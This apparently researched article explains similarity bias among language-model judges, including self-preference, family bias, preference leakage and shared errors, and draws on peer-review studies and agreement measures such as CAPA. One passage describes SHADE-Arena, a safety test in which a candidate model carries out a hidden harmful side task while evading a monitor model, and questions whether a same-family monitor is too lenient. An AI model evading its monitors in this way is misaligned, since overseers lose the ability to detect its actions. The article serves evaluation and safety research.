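# Similarity bias when language models grade other language models

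## What similarity bias is and what a judge's score contains

Developers need to know which language models are better at writing essays, medical advice, legal drafts and computer code. Programs can check some of this work, such as by running tests on code, but they can't check most open-ended writing this way, and human readers are slow and expensive. Since about 2023, developers have therefore handed much of the grading to other language models. The grading model is called a judge, and the model whose outputs it scores is called a candidate.

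Similarity bias is extra credit that a judge gives a candidate because it resembles the judge, beyond what the quality of the output warrants. The best-known case is self-preference, in which a model grades its own answers too generously. Resemblance can mean anything from being the same model to getting the same questions wrong. The definition also presupposes some idea of the output's quality, which is what the developer wanted the judge to supply.

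### How a language model grades

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt. In single-answer grading, it reads one question and one answer, writes a short explanation and gives a number. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 1 to 10. For example, one question in its test set, MT-Bench, is a request for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. A judge might write that the post is lively but covers little local culture, and give it a 7. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, and a model's score is its average over the 160 answers. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94 and LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, averaged 2.61.

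In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, also calculated $295 and chose the second answer. It found the correct total, $280, when the researchers gave it the problem alone, so the wrong answer had misled it. Judges also tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, once in each order.

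The third format replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria. The prompt used in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes an example in which a user requests a sentence in lower case and the assistant replies "Here is a sentence". The criterion is that the sentence be all in lowercase, and the verdict is false because of the capital H. The candidate's score is the share of criteria it meets, or a weighted sum. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. Some criteria are negative, so a candidate loses points for meeting them.

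Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten candidates make 45 pairs and forty make 780. Single scores scale better, but Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The format also affects the size of the bias. On a test of instruction-following with criteria that a program can verify, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference much more severe in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it compares that answer directly with another model's.

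### Where judges work in 2026

Public leaderboards depend heavily on language models as judges. One example is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the grading method for each of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index. Five of the nine, with 60% of the total weight, use a language model somewhere in the grading. In four of those five, the judge is a single OpenAI model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna, and the index also ranks OpenAI's models. This is less of a concern in two of the four, where the judge only compares an answer with a known correct one, which leaves little room for the judge's own preferences.

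The fifth test, AA-Briefcase, leaves more room for similarity bias. It gives candidates long office projects, and part of the score depends on a judge deciding which of two submissions has the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, expressly to reduce bias towards submissions from the same model or model family. Because only one judge from the panel decides each verdict, this dilutes a judge's favouritism across many verdicts but doesn't let the other judges outvote it on any particular verdict.

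Laboratories also use judges on their own models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a test called SHADE-Arena. The candidate receives a long task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without making a monitor suspicious. The monitor is a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6, which reasons about the candidate's record of actions before scoring it. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in roughly 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. The judge and the candidates are all Claude models, and when Opus 4.6 is the candidate, the monitor is based on the same model. If the monitor favored similar models, it would be less suspicious of them than it should be. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether a monitor from another developer would have caught more.

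Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, the score acts as the reward, and Pombal and colleagues cite several recent systems that use rubric verdicts this way. An undeserved point then distorts the reported results and also trains the candidate to produce more of whatever earned the point.

### Four kinds of resemblance

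The simplest resemblance is identity: GPT-4 grades an answer that GPT-4 wrote. Extra credit here is self-preference.

Family bias is extra credit that a judge gives to another model from its own line. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, for example, differ in size, but Google released them as one line, and models in a line usually share much of their training data and method.

A candidate can also be related to a judge through its training data. Suppose a company takes one developer's open model and trains it further on thousands of answers written by another developer's model. The trained model picks up the phrasing and habits of the model that wrote the answers, even though their names show no connection. If the model that wrote the answers, or one related to it, later serves as judge, it may reward that phrasing and those habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) named and measured this effect.

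Finally, two models may make the same mistakes, even if they have no known common ancestry. Two models that each answer half the questions on a test correctly are alike in this sense if they fail on the same half, but not if they fail on opposite halves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of this overlap and found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them on it. This could happen without any preference for a style or a name, because a judge with no answer key relies on its own knowledge and may mark as correct an error that it would have made itself.

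These categories overlap, and a model shares all of them with itself. Anyone can look up a model's name and family, but training data is often secret, and shared errors come to light only when someone runs both models on the same questions. Pombal and colleagues define relatives by family alone, but they acknowledge that most models are probably related to some degree through common data or through training on one another's outputs. They call the definition of relatedness an open question.

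### What a score contains

A judge's score for a candidate mixes several things, and it helps to write them as a sum:

score = candidate quality + judge severity + judge-candidate interaction + noise

Candidate quality is how good the candidate's outputs are. Judge severity is how strict the judge is towards all candidates, and it is negative for a strict judge. The judge-candidate interaction is the effect specific to that pairing after accounting for quality and severity. Noise is chance variation in a single grading, such as from the choice of question. Similarity bias, if there is any, is part of the interaction.

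In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use the same sum for averaged scores but add an overall mean, μ. The average score that judge *j* gives candidate *c* is μ + a(*j*) + b(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*), where *a* is the judge's effect, *b* the candidate's and γ the interaction. To make the split unique, they require the candidate effects to add up to zero, and the interactions to add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate. A positive interaction is therefore always relative, because negative interactions in other pairings must offset it.

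In an invented example, two model families, Ash and Birch, each supply one judge and one candidate, and each judge scores both candidates out of 10.

| | Ash candidate | Birch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ash judge | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Birch judge | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The Ash judge shows no favouritism, even though it gives its relative 8.0, the highest score in the table and two points more than it gives the outsider. The Birch judge, which is unrelated to the Ash candidate, also puts that candidate two points ahead. The mean of all four scores is 6.5. The Ash candidate averages one point above that and the Ash judge half a point above it, and 6.5 + 1 + 0.5 is 8.0. Quality and leniency therefore account for the whole score, and the interaction is zero. Comparing scores only within each judge's row would wrongly suggest that the Ash judge favours its relative and that the Birch judge is hard on its own.

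Now change the numbers slightly.

| | Ash candidate | Birch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ash judge | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Birch judge | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The averages for each judge and each candidate are the same as before, so quality and severity still predict a score of 8.0 when the Ash judge grades the Ash candidate, but the actual score is 8.5. The interaction is +0.5 for both pairings within a family and −0.5 for both pairings across families. The gap between the candidates is now three points in one judge's scores and one point in the other's.

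Even so, the four scores do not show which judges are biased. Interactions must add up to zero, so the calculation splits the interaction evenly between the two judges. The same scores would arise if both judges were equally strict, the Ash candidate were truly one point better, and the Ash judge added two points to that candidate's score while the Birch judge was fair. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more judges or a reference score, which is an independent measure of quality such as ratings from trained people or known answers.

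*Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier studies for making the row-reading mistake. They compared the scores a judge gives itself with the scores it gives others, but a judge that writes good answers will deserve some of the difference. Awuni and colleagues measured the resulting error in a panel of four open model families. By the row comparison, the Qwen judge appeared to favour its own family by 16 percentage points of support and the Yi judge not at all, but Qwen's candidates were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same candidate family, both Qwen and Yi received 7.6 points more from their own family's judge than from the others.

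A judge's overall strictness can also be confused with similarity bias. A judge that passes many of its own faulty answers may pass other models' faulty answers just as often, as Pombal and colleagues point out. A fair test therefore has to compare the judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on those of unrelated models. Pairwise comparison removes this problem because each contest has exactly one winner however strict the judge is, but it doesn't control for differences in candidate quality.

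An interaction between judge and candidate is not always bias. A judge that is good at chemistry will catch mistakes that a weaker judge misses, and will rightly give lower scores to candidates that are weak in chemistry. The interaction term can also miss some bias. If every judge in a study shares a candidate's habits, all of them may overrate it, and the excess will be counted as candidate quality. Without a reference score, "candidate quality" is only the average rating from the judges in the study.

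### The early evidence and the usual remedy

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared how often six models won under language-model judges and under human judges. The humans were 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The human votes served as a reference score, so this was better evidence than a row comparison. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that with limited data and small differences they could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment was difficult because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

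Practitioners mostly took a rule of thumb from this period. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) repeats the advice that the same model should not both write and grade the answers. Goel and colleagues observe that popular leaderboards, including Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval 2.0, leave the judge out of the ranking on the assumption that this solves the problem. Leaving it out does remove self-preference from the published table, but the table still includes models related to the judge, models trained on its outputs and models that share its errors.

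*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) checked whether GPT-4-Turbo, the default judge for the Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard, favoured OpenAI's models over Anthropic's. It ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Claude models lower. Adding Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro as a second judge reduced the discrepancy. The pattern fits family bias, but it would look the same if the judge favoured some feature of GPT answers, whichever model produced it, that human voters care less about.

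*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends always taking the judge from a different family than the system under test. A developer evaluating one product can do this, but the judge may still be related to the system through training data or make the same errors. A leaderboard that ranks models from every major developer can't follow the advice with a single judge, because any strong judge will belong to the same family as some of the models it grades.

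## What peer review and hiring studies show about favouring similar people

Using a judge from a different model family resembles the rule that scientists shouldn't review their close colleagues' work. Funding agencies and journals have long had such rules, and economists and sociologists have studied how reviewers treat close colleagues' work when the rules allow them to review it. Like researchers who study language-model judges, they have to work out why a reviewer gave a high mark. A reviewer who rates a colleague's proposal highly may be doing a favour, or may know the field well enough to see that the proposal is good, or both.

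Homophily is the tendency for ties to form between similar people. Scientists, for example, often write papers with people who prefer the same methods. Affinity bias is an evaluator's tendency to favour people like themselves. Homophily makes affinity bias hard to measure, because similar people also evaluate one another for reasons other than favouritism. For example, an editor will send a paper on brain imaging to people who work on brain imaging.

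### Committees that hire people with their own strengths

In Spain, people who want to become judges or prosecutors take a national exam, and a lottery largely determines who grades them. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012), in *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, used the exams from 2003 to 2007 to test whether evaluators hire people who are strong in the evaluators' own subjects. Officials alphabetised the applicants who had passed a multiple-choice test, drew a starting letter, and divided the list equally among committees of nine. Applicants then took an oral exam, mostly on civil and criminal law, and those who passed took a second, mostly on procedural law. Some committees had more specialists in civil and criminal law than others, but because of the lottery, their applicants should have been equally good on average.

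The 2009 working paper of the same title, which covers 27 committees and 9,299 applicants, shows that specialists were harsher in their own subjects. When a committee's expertise in civil and criminal law was one standard deviation higher, its grades in the first oral exam were 0.25 points lower, out of 25. But the people it hired had scored 0.42 points higher, or 5% of a standard deviation, on the multiple-choice test, which mostly covered the same subjects and which no committee had graded. This difference lost statistical significance when the researchers also controlled for the committee's age, sex and experience, although the estimate barely changed.

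Harsh grading can favour people who resemble the grader. Suppose Ana deserves 16 in criminal law and 13 in procedure, and Luis deserves the reverse. A committee of criminal lawyers requires 14 in criminal law and 12 in procedure, so it hires only Ana. A committee of procedure specialists requires 12 in criminal law and 14 in procedure, so it hires only Luis. Each committee hires the applicant who resembles it without inflating anyone's marks. A language-model judge that was strict about formatting and lax about facts would likewise favour candidates that were careful about formatting.

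Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga argue that even an impartial evaluator might favour applicants who are strong in the evaluator's own subject. An evaluator who knows criminal law can be fairly confident that a poor answer means a poor applicant, so it makes sense to set a higher bar in criminal law and a lower one in subjects they know less well. But people may also specialise in a subject because they think it matters, and then give it too much weight when they hire. The lottery supports the claim that the committee's make-up caused the difference in who got through, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence can't distinguish between these two explanations.

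Other kinds of resemblance have mixed effects, so any claim about similarity bias has to specify the kind of similarity. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga cite an earlier study of the Spanish exams in which applicants had worse chances when most of the committee shared their sex. EHL Insights, a management publication, describes research in which basketball referees called up to 4% fewer fouls on players whose race was similar to their own. It also describes research that found no similarity effect for personality. In the three studies in *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment*, students with human resources experience acted as recruiters, and similarity didn't always make an applicant seem a better fit for the job.

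### Separating knowledge from favouritism

A measure of how good the work turned out to be can help separate reviewers' expertise from their bias. Danielle Li found one for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The paper's 2013 draft covers 93,558 applications that NIH committees reviewed between 1992 and 2005.

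NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and immediate colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. Li studied a looser tie, counting an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Quality was harder to measure because NIH rejects most applications, and the later success of a funded project partly reflects the money. However, applicants for these grants often have nearly finished results to show, which they often publish even if NIH turns them down. Li searched for papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, probably too soon for the grant to have paid for the work, and counted their eventual citations.

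Reviewers also cite good scientists more often, so closeness is itself a sign of quality. Li therefore compared applicants in the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members. The applicants differed in how many of those members were permanent, with four-year terms, and how many were temporary. Permanent and temporary members had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times, but permanent members had more influence over the result. An applicant cited by more permanent members thus had more influential support without, as far as Li could tell, being a better scientist.

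In simplified form, Li's analysis fits this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

Closeness is 1 for an applicant who is close to an influential reviewer and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient *b* is the effect of quality on the committee's decisions about applicants who aren't close. If *c* is positive, close applicants get a boost however good their work is, which Li counts as bias. If *d* is positive, the committee's decisions depend more on quality for close applicants. Li counts this as expertise, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones.

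Even a gap between equally good applicants isn't necessarily favouritism. NIH funded only about a fifth of the applications in Li's data, so a good proposal might get through with a specialist's confident approval but not with an outsider's vague approval. Li also controlled for how selective each committee was, to keep this effect out of the boost in *c*.

In the draft, each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. In the full equation, a bias of about 0.5 points remained, roughly what an applicant would gain if their quality were a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Committees were also better at recognising good work by close applicants. An extra 100 citations was associated with a rise of 1.09 points in the chance of funding for applicants close to a permanent member,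 compared with 0.67 for the others.

Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated these close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The loss of the committees' knowledge about these applicants would have outweighed the gain in fairness. In the published article, Li concludes slightly more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

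This is an argument against barring every close reviewer, but it doesn't justify leaving the bias uncorrected. Recusal removes both *c* and *d*, while the ideal correction would remove only *c*. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li says that getting reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest is a much harder problem. The article also points out that favouritism towards established subfields can discourage newcomers from entering science at all, an effect that a count of citations to existing applicants' work would miss.

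Citations are also an imperfect reference score, because they come from the same community as the reviewers. If neuroscientists overrate a fashionable method, they'll both fund and cite work that uses it. Li acknowledges that famous scientists may be cited because they are famous, which would make favouritism towards them look deserved. The comparison between permanent and temporary members reduces this problem, since it compares applicants cited by equal numbers of reviewers, but it can't correct an error that the whole field shares.

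### Close experts who are harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals closer to their own expertise. The researchers worked with a US medical school to run an experiment within a real grant competition, which attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Some evaluators worked on the disease, and others had never published on it.

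A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured how far these were from the keywords on the evaluator's own papers. They then adjusted for each proposal's and each evaluator's average score, much as one removes candidate quality and judge severity from a judge's scores, so that the remaining differences depended on the pairing. The evaluators closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, a gap of about half the standard deviation of the adjusted scores. If only the closest evaluators' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking.

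Boudreau and colleagues conclude that experts score proposals close to their own field more harshly because they notice more faults. If the experts had been holding back rivals, the effect should have been especially strong for the closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also novel, and the researchers found neither pattern. Distant evaluators' scores were also no more scattered than close ones', so distance didn't simply make evaluators less certain. The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on ruling out the others. The experiment didn't measure how the proposals turned out, so it can't establish that the harsher scores were more accurate overall.

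Both close and distant evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which were those with the most keyword combinations that no earlier paper had used. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign novelty, so these proposals may have been weaker in ways that the statistical controls missed.

Closeness helped applicants at NIH and hurt them at the medical school. Two differences between the studies could each explain the reversal, but the studies don't settle which one does. First, NIH reviewers knew whose work they were reading and discussed it in committee, whereas the medical school's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. Second, the studies measured different kinds of closeness. A reviewer who has cited someone has probably found that person's work useful, but one who only studies the same disease may think the applicant's approach is hopeless.

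### Shared views without personal ties

If favouritism came only from loyalty or self-interest, barring friends and co-authors would mostly solve it. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) looked for favouritism at the journal *PLOS ONE*, where these motives should be weak. The journal instructs reviewers to assess whether a paper is scientifically valid and to ignore its importance and novelty. It can publish as many papers as it likes, so accepting one author's paper doesn't push out another's.

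Researchers studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012 and grouped the reviewers by co-authorship: those who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors, those who had written one with an author's co-author, and those further away. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), scores were about 0.11 points higher with each step closer. Even the second group gave higher scores than the third, although neither had much to gain from helping the author.

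Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute this mainly to "schools of thought", groups of scientists who share assumptions about what makes a result believable. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about how far findings in mice apply to people. A reviewer who trusts mouse studies will see fewer problems in a paper that relies on one, even if the author is a stranger. The researchers also quote a funding panel member who worried that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you".

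The evidence for this explanation is less direct than that from a randomised experiment. Reviewers could see the authors' names, and authors had suggested more than half of the reviewers who were their former co-authors. Some authors presumably suggested people they expected to be kind. The study also had no independent measure of validity, so it can't show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. A panel of language models without a reference score has the same limitation.

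*Lack of peer reviewer diversity advantages scientists from wealthier countries* covers 204,718 submissions to 60 science and engineering journals. It holds quality constant in another way, by comparing different reviewers of the same manuscript. Reviewers from the corresponding author's country were 4.78 percentage points more likely to give a positive review. This comparison doesn't by itself remove differences in how strict the reviewers are. The title of an earlier version gives its finding about hiding names: *The effect of reviewer geographical diversity on evaluations is reduced by anonymizing submissions* (2024).

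The study also shows that a modest preference can have unequal effects. Authors from countries with many reviewers, such as the United States, China and India, were 8–9 times more likely to get a reviewer from their own country. Even if reviewers from every country favoured their compatriots equally, authors from these countries would benefit far more often. Models from two or three developers would have the same advantage on a leaderboard if those developers supplied all the judges.

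### What carries over to language models

We can learn little about model judges from human evidence about loyalty and rivalry, because a language model has no career to advance, no friends among the candidates and no expectation that a candidate will return the favour. A company that chooses a judge for its own product may have an interest in the result, but that is a separate problem from how the judge scores. The *PLOS ONE* study is more relevant because it found favouritism even among people with little to gain from it. Two models that learned from similar data may share assumptions about what a good answer looks like, as members of a school of thought do. The shared errors that Goel and colleagues measured would have a similar effect.

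The harshness of close experts probably carries over less well to language models. A medical researcher who reviews a proposal on a familiar disease has done different experiments from the applicant and may have seen the proposed method fail. A model grading its own answer has no such separate experience, although it may still catch a slip on rereading. A larger model grading a smaller one from the same family knows more and might well be harsher, but it may still miss errors that the whole family makes.

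Excluding close evaluators may also sacrifice less expertise when the evaluators are models. In a narrow scientific field, the people who understand a proposal are often the applicant's intellectual allies or rivals, so knowledge and closeness are hard to separate. A model from another developer may know as much chemistry as one from the candidate's own family, in which case a developer can avoid the related judge and lose little. Li's trade-off still applies when the only judge good enough for a hard task is related to one of the candidates. It may then be better to estimate the judge's undeserved boost to that candidate and subtract it than to discard the judge's verdicts.

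Researchers can also run cleaner experiments on models than on people. Li had to rely on an accident of how NIH committees worked, and no reviewer in the medical school experiment scored more than 15 of the 150 proposals. A language model can score every proposal, then score them all again with the names removed. But a leaderboard with a single model judge applies the same biases to every verdict, while the *PLOS ONE* manuscripts went to 21,665 reviewers, whose individual biases partly cancel out across thousands of papers.

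These lessons apply most directly when language models review scientific papers, because a related model may have helped write the manuscript. If a model reviewer gives model-written papers higher marks than human-written ones, the reason might be similarity bias, but the model-written papers might also be clearer, or the reviewer might reward polished prose whoever wrote it. Distinguishing similarity bias from these other explanations would require marks from unrelated model reviewers and independent evidence of whether the papers' claims were right.

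## Measuring how alike a judge and a candidate are

The two studies of grant reviewers measured closeness differently, and anyone who tests a language-model judge for similarity bias also has to choose a measure. At least five are available, and two models may be close on one but far apart on another. The table lists the measures roughly in order of what they require. An API lets outsiders send prompts to a company's model without access to its inner workings.

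| Measure | What it requires | Does it work through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Family label | The models' names | Yes |
| Training lineage | Records of each model's base model and training data | Yes, if the developers publish the records |
| Text-embedding similarity | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Yes |
| Probability of the candidate's text | The judge's probability for each word of a text it didn't write | Only if the API returns these probabilities |
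| Overlap in errors | Both models' answers to the same questions, and an answer key | Yes, in a simplified form |

### Names and training history

A family label requires no testing, and it predicts shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, and 71 on Stanford's HELM. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after adjustment for accuracy and other features.

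But labels miss some very close pairs. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The label is also a weak guide to how often a judge will accept a candidate's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula shows why:

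share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ is 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the joint figure is 9.5%, so a developer gains little by picking an unrelated judge that is less accurate.

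Among recent models too, errors may be only slightly more correlated within families than across them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options, errors correlated at 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. On a mix of easier tests, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.46.

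Training lineage can reveal connections between models that aren't clear from their names. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by another 7.6 points among models on Hugging Face, where developers usually disclose the architecture. But even with a complete record of lineage, it is hard to tell how much resemblance survives further training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two open training pipelines and found that distinctive habits, such as stock openings, emerged when developers trained the models on example answers. Later training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others.

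### Similar text

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. To compare a judge with a candidate, a researcher gives both the same prompts, embeds their answers and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. This method works for essays and advice, which have no answer key.

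In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and described the answers as forming two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between people's answers.

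A high similarity is hard to interpret, however, because any two answers to one question share a topic. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. A judge's similarity to one candidate therefore means little unless we also know its similarity to other candidates on the same prompts.

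Embeddings also fail to capture much of what makes a model's writing recognisable. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.14 with the ratings for form, which was not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85 even though the raters gave it 1 out of 5 for form.

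Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 features of their text. They scored each feature on a scale where 1 means that answers from different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are as unlike as randomly paired answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.91. Openings scored 0.12 and closings 0.10, which made them the features that most distinguished the models. If a judge rewards openings like its own, embedding similarity will barely reflect that resemblance.

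Models can appear to be growing more alike or less alike, depending on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that models' outputs had become less diverse over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues, who compared five families of open models, also found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Models moved apart on 14 of the 21 features on which the distance changed significantly. For free text, a study of similarity bias should therefore measure content and style separately.

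### How predictable the judge finds the text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. A researcher can feed a candidate's answer to the judge and record the probability it assigns to each token. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per token. The inverse of 1/4 is 4, which is the text's perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the judge, and a perplexity of 4 means that the judge is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

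The judge's perplexity on an answer reflects wording and rhythm as well as content. It can be measured for a single answer, so it can show which of a candidate's answers are more like the judge's. Low perplexity is also one proposed explanation for the bias itself. But an answer can have low perplexity without resembling the judge's writing, because every model finds a plain sentence or a famous quotation predictable. A fairer measure would subtract how predictable other models find the same text, and how predictable the judge finds text in general. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between judges should use probability per character.

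The practical obstacle is that many commercial APIs return probabilities only for text the model itself generates, or return none at all. With an open model, a researcher can calculate probabilities for any text directly.

### From raw agreement to CAPA

Measures based on errors avoid the problem of shared topics by using questions with known answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions and get 80 right, with this breakdown:

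| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 70 | 10 |
| First model wrong | 10 | 10 |

The judge and the candidate choose the same wrong option on five of the ten questions that both get wrong. They therefore give the same answer to 75 of the 100 questions, a raw agreement of 75%. Raw agreement largely reflects how often the models are right. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on about 81% of such questions even if their errors were unrelated, and two models with 50% accuracy would agree on 33%.

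Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. It starts from the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 80% here. If their errors were independent, two models that are each 80% accurate would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both be wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, or 68% in total. Error consistency is the excess over this figure divided by the largest possible excess, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

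Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to fix this and to use models' confidence. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option, here 0.75.
2. Expected agreement is the share on which independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Both are right with probability 0.64. Both are wrong with probability 0.04, and if each picks at random among the three wrong options, they match a third of the time, which adds 0.013. The total is 0.653.
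3. CAPA is the normalised difference: (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

The models achieved about 28% of the agreement possible beyond what their accuracy predicts. A CAPA of zero would mean no excess agreement, and a negative value would mean less agreement than between independent models. If the models had chosen different wrong options on all ten shared failures, CAPA would be 0.13. If they had chosen the same wrong option every time, it would be 0.42. Error consistency would be 0.375 in both cases.

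Older statistics for agreement between human raters, such as Cohen's kappa, don't solve the problem. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. In multiple choice, option A means something different in each question, so these frequencies carry no information about the models. It also doesn't adjust for accuracy. In an example from *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which uses CAPA to compare models' answers across languages, two raters get the same five of six questions right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's kappa is 0.71, while CAPA, calculated with the three steps above, is 0.43.

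The full version of CAPA replaces each model's chosen option with its probabilities for all the options. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. Averaging these sums over all questions gives the observed agreement. For the expected agreement, the average probability that each model gives the correct option, written p̄₁ and p̄₂, takes the place of accuracy:

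expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Comparing models' probabilities, rather than only their chosen answers, helps when the models are nearly undecided. If one model splits its probability 49–51 between two options and the other splits it 51–49, their chosen answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical.

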